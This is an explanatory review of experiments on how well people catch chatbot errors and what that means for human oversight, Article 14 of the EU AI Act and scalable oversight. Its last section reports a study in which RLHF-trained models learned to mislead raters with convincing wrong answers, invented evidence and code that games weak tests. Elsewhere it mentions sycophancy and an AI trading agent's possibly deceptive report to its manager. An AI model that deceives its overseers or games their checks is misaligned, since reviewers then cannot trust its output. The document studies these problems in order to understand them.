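Explanations made people accept more of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised the share of wrong answers people caught from 21.8% to 31.8%, and people also accepted slightly more right answers. The effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers, so sources met the standard in this experiment.

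Adding an explanation to the sources cut the catch rate to 23.1% but raised acceptance of right answers. On these figures, people would be more accurate with both sources and an explanation than with sources alone if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time. Current chatbots are right much more often than that on most factual questions, so the design that helps users catch the most errors may not be the one that gives them the most correct answers.

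Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who opened one got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. They still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some participants also took the presence of links as a sign that the answer was reliable, which would mislead them if the linked pages didn't support it.

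When answers had no explanation, adding sources increased the time people spent by about 11 seconds on right answers and 30 seconds on wrong ones. People were also less satisfied with sources alone, rating the justification for right answers 4.45 out of 7, compared with 5.99 when they had both sources and an explanation.

An explanation that contradicts itself can help people catch an error. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which make Brazil's share about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so something else about those questions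 may account for the difference.

People read more of the evidence when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight disputed claims. Each claim came with two source documents that opened in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Participants overall used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. However, the alternative to using a verdict was to recommend more research, which is easier than giving a different answer. Everyone had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. Explanations again discouraged reading. Of the people without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those with one.

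The clearest case for leaving out the verdict comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people judged whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Ten groups of about 72 people saw different parts of this output or none of it. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, where its verdict was right only about 60% of the time.

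People who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

People who saw only the search results and selected quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, a significant gain over 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference.

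Of nine forms of help, only quotations without a verdict significantly raised overall accuracy. They probably help because they make checking easier, as the route drawn on the maze did, but leave people nothing to defer to. The measured benefit is likely somewhat exaggerated because it is the best of nine results.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing discourages quick acceptance of an AI's answer by making people do something before they see it, such as wait or commit to their own answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in aviation and medicine. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice and found that it reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. The designs that reduced over-reliance most were often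 the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thought.

Lower over-reliance also doesn't show that cognitive forcing meets the standard, because people who have committed to an answer may stick to it when the AI is right. Committing to an answer also offers limited protection when the AI can argue. In the study by Jones and colleagues, all participants had answered before their conversations, and many still gave up correct answers they had been confident about.

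In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested whether it helps to work alone before using a chatbot. They gave 393 people seven documents about a company that had polluted a town's water and offered to deal with the contamination if the town dropped its lawsuits. Participants wrote an essay on whether the town should accept the offer. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use the chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

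With 30 minutes, people who started without the chatbot tended to write better essays than those who had it from the beginning. With 10 minutes, the pattern reversed, and essays averaged 3.80 points with early access to the chatbot and 2.75 with no access.

Among people who had 30 minutes, those with the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than those who never had it. Yet all groups rated their own critical thinking about the same, so they may not have noticed any difference.

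The essay scores were based mainly on the number of valid arguments and references to the documents, and the researchers found no case in testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document. The experiment therefore can't show whether thinking first helps people catch errors. It does suggest that advice to try a problem alone first can backfire for someone in a hurry.

### Stated uncertainty

A chatbot can also express doubt about its own answer. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which openings such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance. Kim and colleagues note that only some ways of expressing uncertainty help people rely on AI appropriately.

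Hedging helps people sort right answers from wrong ones only if the chatbot hedges mainly when it is wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, the chatbot hedges on 20, and each hedge makes the user 25 percentage points more likely to reject the answer. The user will reject five more answers on average. If the chatbot hedges at random, four of those five will be right. If 16 of the 20 hedged answers are wrong, four of the five will be errors.

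People respond to stated uncertainty even when it is uninformative. Warren and colleagues chose claims so that the AI's stated certainty was unrelated to whether it was right. Participants still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. In ordinary use, relying less on low-certainty verdicts would be sensible if low certainty usually meant a higher chance of error.

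Showing users an accurate confidence score may not be enough to help them catch errors. Jain and colleagues' assistant was fairly well calibrated, and its confidence was 62% or lower on every sentence in the main results. When its verdict was wrong, people who saw the verdict and score still did worse than people without help. A score of 60% is a reason to check the evidence rather than adopt the verdict, especially as people working alone were more accurate than the assistant on these sentences.

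Hedging takes almost no extra time to read. Its main cost is the right answers that people reject because of it.

### Clarifying questions, tone and a button to verify

Chatbots increasingly ask clarifying questions before they answer, which can improve their answers but may also make users check them less. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday planning tasks, each with three firm requirements. One task was to choose a smart lock and have it installed within a week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked about two preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Each person saw three responses, two of which broke one requirement each, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

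| Responses accepted unchanged | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses | 39% | 52% |

The questions raised acceptance of correct and faulty responses by similar amounts, the opposite of a general warning's effect. Some of the increase was reasonable, because the responses fit people's preferences better and people asked for fewer changes as a matter of taste. But people who had answered questions also spent less time reading the response (55 seconds compared with 81) and felt less need to double-check it. They were more satisfied with the assistant, so a company that measured only satisfaction would see an improvement.

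Participants were more likely to miss an error when it was in a part of the plan that the assistant had asked about. They named the error in 23% of those cases, compared with 37% when it was elsewhere in the plan. Someone who has just chosen to install the lock themselves may see that the plan respects this choice, feel the matter is settled and overlook the delivery date.

People did not always act on errors they noticed. In 24% of the cases where participants later said they had noticed the error, they had not asked the assistant to change that part. They may have misremembered, since they answered only after the researchers had explained the error.

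In a Penn State experiment, people found false health information more credible when an AI assistant was more conversational (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The 477 participants put a question to what they thought was a new AI health assistant, which always gave a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

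Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had a button they could click to verify the answer, and some had to click the button before going on. The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among those who clicked the button. Nearly half of the people who could choose whether to click it did so.

People who chose to click the button may already have been more sceptical. The experiment also can't show whether the button makes people more willing to accept true answers, as a good verification tool should, because nobody saw a true answer.

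### Marks on suspect steps

Software can direct readers of long written reasoning to the steps most likely to be wrong. Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, a tool that splits the reasoning into sentences and identifies which earlier steps each one depends on. It checks factual claims against web sources and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. It marks suspect steps in red and shows which later steps rely on them. In principle, a check like this could flag the unsupported multiplication in the well problem.

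The marks are often wrong, since the tool finds about 80% of faulty steps but only 31% of the steps it marks are faulty. If a piece of reasoning had 100 checkable steps and 10 were faulty, the tool would mark about 26 steps, of which 8 would be faulty and 18 sound, and would miss two faulty steps.

A reader who can judge the marked steps has 26 to check instead of 100 and could find eight of the ten errors. If readers can't judge those steps and trust the marks, they would reject 18 sound steps. Either kind of reader would miss the other two errors if they assumed that unmarked steps were sound.

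Chen and colleagues accept many false alarms because they consider a missed error worse than an unnecessary check. When they gave GPT-5 a simple instruction to judge each sentence, 43% of its marks were correct and it found only 66% of the faulty steps. Accepting false alarms makes sense when readers can check the marked steps. ReasonDiag makes checking easier by showing the web evidence or the premises behind each mark.

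Sixteen people who tried the tool rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors. One said finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning". Each session lasted about 50 minutes, including training, and covered only two examples. The researchers did not compare these people with a group reading plain text or measure how often they believed a false mark. Students in Zhou and colleagues' study did locate more errors with interactive displays, but those displays did not mark any step as suspect.

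### Whether the benefit lasts

Kim, Warren and Zheng each tested people in a single short session, so their experiments can't show what happens once the aid is gone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month. In three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether news headlines with images were real or fabricated, discussed the same items with an AI that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

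Conversations with the AI raised accuracy on the items discussed by about 21 percentage points, but participants did not get better at judging news by themselves. Their accuracy on new items after the conversations was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, and nearly all of the decline was on fabricated items. Their accuracy before using the AI in each session fell by 6.8 points over the month, though this drop could be due to chance.

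The study had no comparison group that judged the same news without AI, so tiredness or waning interest could explain the decline. The kind of conversation may also matter. Guiding questions from the AI correlated with higher unaided accuracy on fabricated items at the start of sessions, and giving the answer immediately correlated with lower accuracy. These correlations come from an exploratory analysis of many conversational strategies, so they justify only further tests.

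Practice may help users more than an aid does. During Jain and colleagues' experiments, people's unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, though this may be partly because more accurate participants were more likely to return. By then, quotations no longer gave a significant benefit, and seeing the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate on the sentences where it was least confident. An aid that helps beginners may therefore need to be changed or removed as they improve. Payment and immediate feedback also made Shaw and Nave's participants better at rejecting wrong answers, but chatbot users rarely get either.

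### A procedure for a hard question

The steps below are for questions important enough to justify the time. The procedure as a whole is untested. A step that turns up nothing, or that the user can't complete, is not evidence that the answer is wrong.

1. Unless time is short, write down a tentative answer and the facts it depends on before asking the chatbot. Zhi and colleagues' participants tended to write better essays this way when they had 30 minutes, but not when they had 10. The effect on catching a chatbot's errors is untested in their study, and results for cognitive forcing in general are mixed.

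2. Ask for sources, open them and find the passage that supports the answer. Kim and colleagues found that sources raised the catch rate, and Jain and colleagues found that selected quotations raised accuracy. Reading the sources before the chatbot's explanation may help further, since explanations seem to discourage people from opening them, but this order is untested.

3. Compare the answer with every requirement in the original question, including the parts the chatbot has already asked about. Zheng and colleagues' participants missed the most errors there. Whether a deliberate comparison would fix this is untested.

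4. Look for statements that contradict each other, then ask what else would have to be true for the argument to work. The heart patient, for example, could ask whether the two hospitals treat equally ill patients. Kim and colleagues' participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Park and colleagues found that an instruction to look for missing premises helped an AI model find them but also caused more false alarms. The instruction is untested on human readers.

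5. Choose a check that would give a different result if the answer were wrong, and work out the expected result first. Programmers who produced evidence of a defect through a targeted check usually fixed it. They chose their own checks, so the benefit of telling people to do this is untested.

6. Take any remaining doubt to an independent source. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people repeated their questions using follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong. Their final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases, and their confidence rose more often than it fell. The three changes were all corrections, so follow-up questions have some value. But in seven of the 11 cases where people got past a wrong answer from ChatGPT, they had checked sources. A direct comparison between follow-up questions and independent sources is untested.

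7. If no available check is likely to reveal an error, consider whether acting on a wrong answer would be worse than waiting. If it would, leave the question open or ask someone with the relevant knowledge. This step follows from the earlier calculation about suspending judgement, and its effect on people's decisions is untested.

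## What low catch rates mean for human oversight

A user who checks an answer to their own question mainly protects themselves. In human oversight, a person reviews AI output and has the ability and authority to stop or correct it, and employers and lawmakers rely on that person to keep the AI's errors from harming others.

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI to draft 1,000 decisions a month, and a caseworker reads each draft before it goes out. The argument that the caseworker's review makes the decisions safe has four premises.

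1. The caseworker examines every draft.
2. The caseworker can usually tell a right decision from a wrong one.
3. The caseworker acts on doubt, by correcting the draft or holding it back.
4. The caseworker and the AI tend to make mistakes on different cases.

If all four are true, few wrong decisions go out, because the caseworker catches most of what the AI gets wrong.

### Where the premises fail

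People often accept AI output without examining it. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants, for example, never opened a source. A caseworker whose job is to read drafts will probably do better, but can still read a draft without testing it. Most of the programmers who missed a silent defect had checked the code, but in ways that could not expose the defect.

Knowing the field doesn't guarantee that a reviewer can tell right answers from wrong ones. Teachers who could see which answers were correct still only partly corrected wrong grades.

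Even reviewers who have doubts may not act on them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI trading agent that bought shares after insider tips and told its manager it had considered the tips. According to the answer key, this message was not deceptive, because it disclosed the tips. Three people working alone all judged it not deceptive, with 50–75% confidence. Three others saw an AI's arguments for both answers, and all called the message deceptive, with only 25–50% confidence. A caseworker with similar doubts would also need the time and permission to hold a decision back.

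The fourth premise fails if the same things mislead the caseworker and the AI. If both misread an ambiguous payslip in the same way, the caseworker will approve the wrong decision and feel sure of it.

### How many errors get through

If the reviewer corrects every error they catch and leaves right outputs alone, the share of outputs that are still wrong after review is

AI's error rate × (1 − catch rate)

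The figures below are illustrative. They compare a weaker AI with a stronger one that makes fewer errors, which are also harder to catch.

| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | 20% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 40% | 10% |
| Wrong drafts (of 1,000) | 200 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 5 |
| **Errors that get through** | **120 (12%)** | **45 (4.5%)** |
| Reduction due to review | 8 points | 0.5 points |
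| Drafts read per error caught | 12.5 | 200 |

Claimants are better off with the stronger AI, since 4.5% of decisions are wrong instead of 12%. But the caseworker now adds almost nothing to the accuracy of those decisions. An office that credits human review for its low error rate would be mistaken, and might then trust the same review to protect claimants from a worse AI.

As AI improves, the catch rate could fall, either because the remaining errors are subtler or because checking is less often worth the effort when errors are rare. Even if it stayed at 40%, reviewing the stronger AI's answers would lower the error rate by only 2 percentage points, because there would be fewer errors to catch.

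Reviewers also change right answers to wrong ones. With the weaker AI, the caseworker could introduce errors into up to 80 of the 800 right drafts, or one in ten, before review did more harm than good. With the stronger AI, the limit is five of 950, or one in 190. So a reviewer must be very reliable to improve the output of a system that is already right 95% of the time.

Every error has equal weight in these counts. Reading 200 drafts to catch one error may be worthwhile if that error would have left a family without income. But the office would need to know that the caseworker catches serious errors, and the overall catch rate doesn't show this.

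### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

"Scalable oversight" refers to methods for judging the work of AI systems that are more capable than their judges. In an encouraging early result, Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. People did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues think many people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. People may also have sent more messages about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't show that talking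 to the model was useless.

A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can outscore both the model and their own unaided work, without evaluating the model's arguments. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 of 100 two-choice questions and would guess the other 70, for an average of 65 right. The model gets 70 right, and it is wrong equally often on questions the person knows and questions they don't. By combining their 30 answers with the model's other 70, the person gets 30 + 49 = 79 right. They correct nine of the model's errors using facts they already knew, and accept the other 21.

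Now suppose the model improves until it knows everything the person knows and misses only five of the other 70 questions. The same strategy gives 30 + 65 = 95 right answers, which is what the model scores alone. The person corrects nothing and accepts all five errors. Someone who saw only the score rise from 79 to 95 might think oversight had improved.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer themselves, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. In the first experiment, 192 people could question a language model before answering. Half had no other help and got 69% right, significantly less than the 75% the model scored alone. The other half first read AI-written arguments for both answers and got 73% right, not significantly different from the model's score. In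 a longer version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that seeing both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong. The arguments may have helped people catch errors, but not enough for them to score higher than they would have by accepting every answer the model gave.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Its 106 participants, freelancers in the United Kingdom, each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, knowing the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without generative AI. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

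The suggested questions made no significant difference. People with them got 73% right and people without them got 74%, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants each did about 16 hours of research and were no more accurate than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without checking it. Subject experts reviewed the suggested questions for the answers GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

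After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. One participant who accepted a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed" it. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency of people to look for and favour information that supports what they already believe.

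Some of that rise is reasonable, however. Suppose a participant is 75% confident in the AI's answer, and their research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time and never count against a right one. If they find nothing against the answer, their confidence should rise to 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or about 81%. This rise is reasonable even when the answer is wrong, because the participant can't tell that it is. The mistake is to treat finding nothing as strong evidence that the answer is right when the search would probably have missed an error.

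### People and models that make different mistakes

A reviewer who is less accurate than an AI can still improve its output if the two make different mistakes. To measure how often this could happen, Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight datasets. Most tasks resembled work that an overseer of AI might do, such as judging whether a household robot should refuse a request or whether an assistant's message is deceptive. Three people judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

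Unaided people were right on 62.5% of items and the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. On 12.7% of items only people were right, and on 15.5% only Sonnet was. Someone who always knew which answer to use would therefore score 78.0%. The results for a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, were similar. Correctness on each item correlated more strongly between the two models (0.60) than between the models and people (0.41), so a person's second opinion offered more new information than another model's.

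These figures support the fourth premise, but the choice of tasks favoured it. Shi and colleagues chose only tasks on which a screening model had scored below 70%, and both models are weaker than the best current ones. People would have fewer errors to correct on tasks that AI nearly always gets right.

The researchers also tested two kinds of AI assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short argument. People saw them in random order and did not know which one Sonnet preferred. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit.

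| Human accuracy | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All items, without assistance | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All items, with assistance | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items the AI got wrong, without assistance | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Items the AI got wrong, with assistance | 20.6% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely moved because people did better on items the AI got right (by 7.3 and 11.5 points) and worse on those it got wrong. The share of all items on which people could have corrected the AI fell from about 13% to between 7% and 8%. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would see little change, or a small improvement, even though its reviewers were catching fewer of the AI's errors.

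Assistance also made people less likely to recognise unsafe plans for a household robot. They judged 89.7% of these correctly without assistance, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller questions.

Offering people more than one answer did little to stop them from following the AI. On the deception task, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have been more accurate. Perhaps Sonnet argued more convincingly for the answer it preferred.

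These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. The AI assistants also lacked web search, which the models in the comparison had on two of the datasets. That difference may partly explain why accuracy fell 26 points on one of those datasets, a set of factual questions, when people saw candidate answers.

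An organization might ask people to help only when the AI is unsure. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They selected the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers. On 122 test questions, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, which was higher than the model's own 37.7% by less than one question.

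With AI assistance, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, but only the first gain was statistically significant. Unlike Shi and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found no sign that assistance made people worse on the second group of questions, but they also found little evidence that it helped people catch errors. Most of the improvement came from people adopting right answers that the office could have taken directly from the model.

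Sending people only the uncertain cases also fails when the model's confidence is uninformative. On Xu and colleagues' three deception tasks, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Across all the tasks, people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, but using confidence to choose between the human and model answers raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over the model alone. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, model, assistance and confidence measure. On average, even the best rule for each combination did slightly worse than always using the more accurate of the two sources.

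Splitting up a question can also remove the part that needs human judgement. Xu and colleagues asked people to decide whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. When the conversation was about gardening, GPT-5-mini split the task into gardening questions, so nobody had to consider whether the AI was suspicious. Final accuracy with this method was 0% on all three deception tasks, though it was tested on only a few items. In a benefits office, a caseworker might similarly confirm every figure in a draft without considering whether the AI had applied the right rule.

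AI assistance doesn't have to encourage people to copy the AI's answers. In Jain and colleagues' study, people judged more accurately when they saw selected quotations without a verdict. Shi and colleagues suggest testing that approach on safety tasks, along with asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's advice.

### When the human is wrong

A reviewer who overrides an AI may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues' first group would have scored 6 points higher if it had never disagreed with the AI. The risk grows as models become more accurate, and it affects experts too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got the right final answer on 49, including several that were counted as wrong until it found errors in the human solutions.

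The answers that people use to judge an AI can also be wrong. Suppose an AI is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions and the human answer key is wrong on 40 others. The AI and the key will disagree on 60 questions, and the AI will be right on 40 of them. A reviewer who always sides with the key will correct 20 errors and introduce 40.

Wrong answer keys also distort measured catch rates. If the key marks a right answer as wrong, a person who accepts that answer appears to have missed an error. Shi and colleagues found a possible case in their data, where people seemed to have relied too much on one AI's verdict that another AI's behaviour was suspicious. When the researchers read the transcript, they found that the second AI had leaked data, as the first had said. Their selection rule also allowed up to one label in ten to be wrong, so the key may be wrong on some of the 12.7% of items where people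 seemed to correct Sonnet.

None of this makes it safe to accept AI answers without reading them. An expert who disagrees with an AI has reason to investigate, and should check their own work too.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes verify a hard answer without trusting either the AI or a human reader. The AI writes its proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules. Tone, fluency and reputation don't affect the result. A person who can't follow the proof can still know that the theorem is true.

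Someone must still confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. A careless statement involving subtraction could have a valid proof but differ from the conjecture its author had in mind. But the statement may be a few lines long when the proof is thousands of lines long, so a person has much less to read.

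A formal proof must also state every premise it uses. In the village well problem, a chatbot could not formally prove from the separate figures alone that both wells run dry in 1% of summers. It would have to add the assumption that the wells fail independently. The clerk would see that assumption in the statement, though Lean could not check whether it was true of the wells.

Most questions people ask a chatbot are not stated in a form that software can check. Whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, for example, depends on documents, disputed facts and the meaning of words like "reasonable". A benefits office could still have software check the arithmetic and dates, leaving the caseworker more time for the parts that need judgement.

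### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act, among other laws, relies on human reviewers. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Companies must enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also help overseers stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system.

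These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm Cooley, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For high-risk AI built into products, the trade association Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028.

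Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers reviewers' power to override an AI, their knowledge of its limits and their awareness of automation bias. The power to override lets them act on doubts, and knowing the system's limits may help them recognise errors. But awareness of automation bias is a weak protection. Participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues knew that the AI was sometimes wrong and still did no better than someone who accepted every answer.

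The article requires effective oversight but sets no minimum catch rate. A company could train its reviewers about automation bias and give them a stop button without knowing whether they catch half of the errors or one in 20. It could find out by planting known errors among real drafts, provided it removed any that reviewers missed before the decisions went out. Regulators could reasonably ask for this evidence, although the article doesn't mention such a test.

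The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum uses. If 20% of identifications are wrong and each person independently catches 40% of the errors, adding a second reviewer reduces uncaught errors from 12% of identifications to 20% × 0.6 × 0.6 = 7.2%. If both people miss the same errors, perhaps because the two faces look alike, the figure stays at 12%. The benefit of a second reviewer therefore depends on the two making different mistakes, as it does for a person and an AI.

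### When mistaken approval trains the model

Human judgements of AI output can also shape later models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model then learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This method uses human ratings as a proxy for correctness, so a wrong answer that people approve of gets the same reward as a right one.

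If raters approved 60% of convincing wrong answers and 30% of clumsy ones, a model that can't solve a problem could double its chance of approval by making its wrong answer more convincing. Developers who track approval would see progress even though the model solves no more problems than before. The same could happen if they treated users' silence as approval, since a silent user may not have noticed the error.

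Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the passage questions, they trained one reward model on ratings of similar answers and another on general user preferences. They rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, much like those human evaluators tended to write. People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program.

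| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate, but people approved their answers more often afterward. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence for them. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. People did not seem to be checking less, since they used the full three minutes on the passages before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

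Later work casts serious doubt on Wen and colleagues' results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They corrected the bugs in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim, though they accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. The original figures still show that approval can rise without accuracy, but they are not a reliable estimate of the effects of ordinary training.

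Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, also suggests that ratings are only part of the cause. Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on training from human preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it at each stage of training in three families of open models. Most of it was present after the models had learned from example answers, before preference training began. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Sycophancy is not the same as making errors convincing, so these results don't settle whether approval teaches models to hide mistakes. But they suggest that developers should examine the example answers as well as the ratings.

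Models don't necessarily learn every mistake in their feedback. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes evidence that a strong model trained by a weaker one can correct some of its teacher's errors, although flawed feedback still rewards answers that only seem good. Raters' random mistakes should be easier to overcome than mistakes most raters share, because random mistakes partly cancel out. If nearly all raters approve a fluent argument with a missing premise, collecting more ratings will only make the reward for such arguments more consistent.
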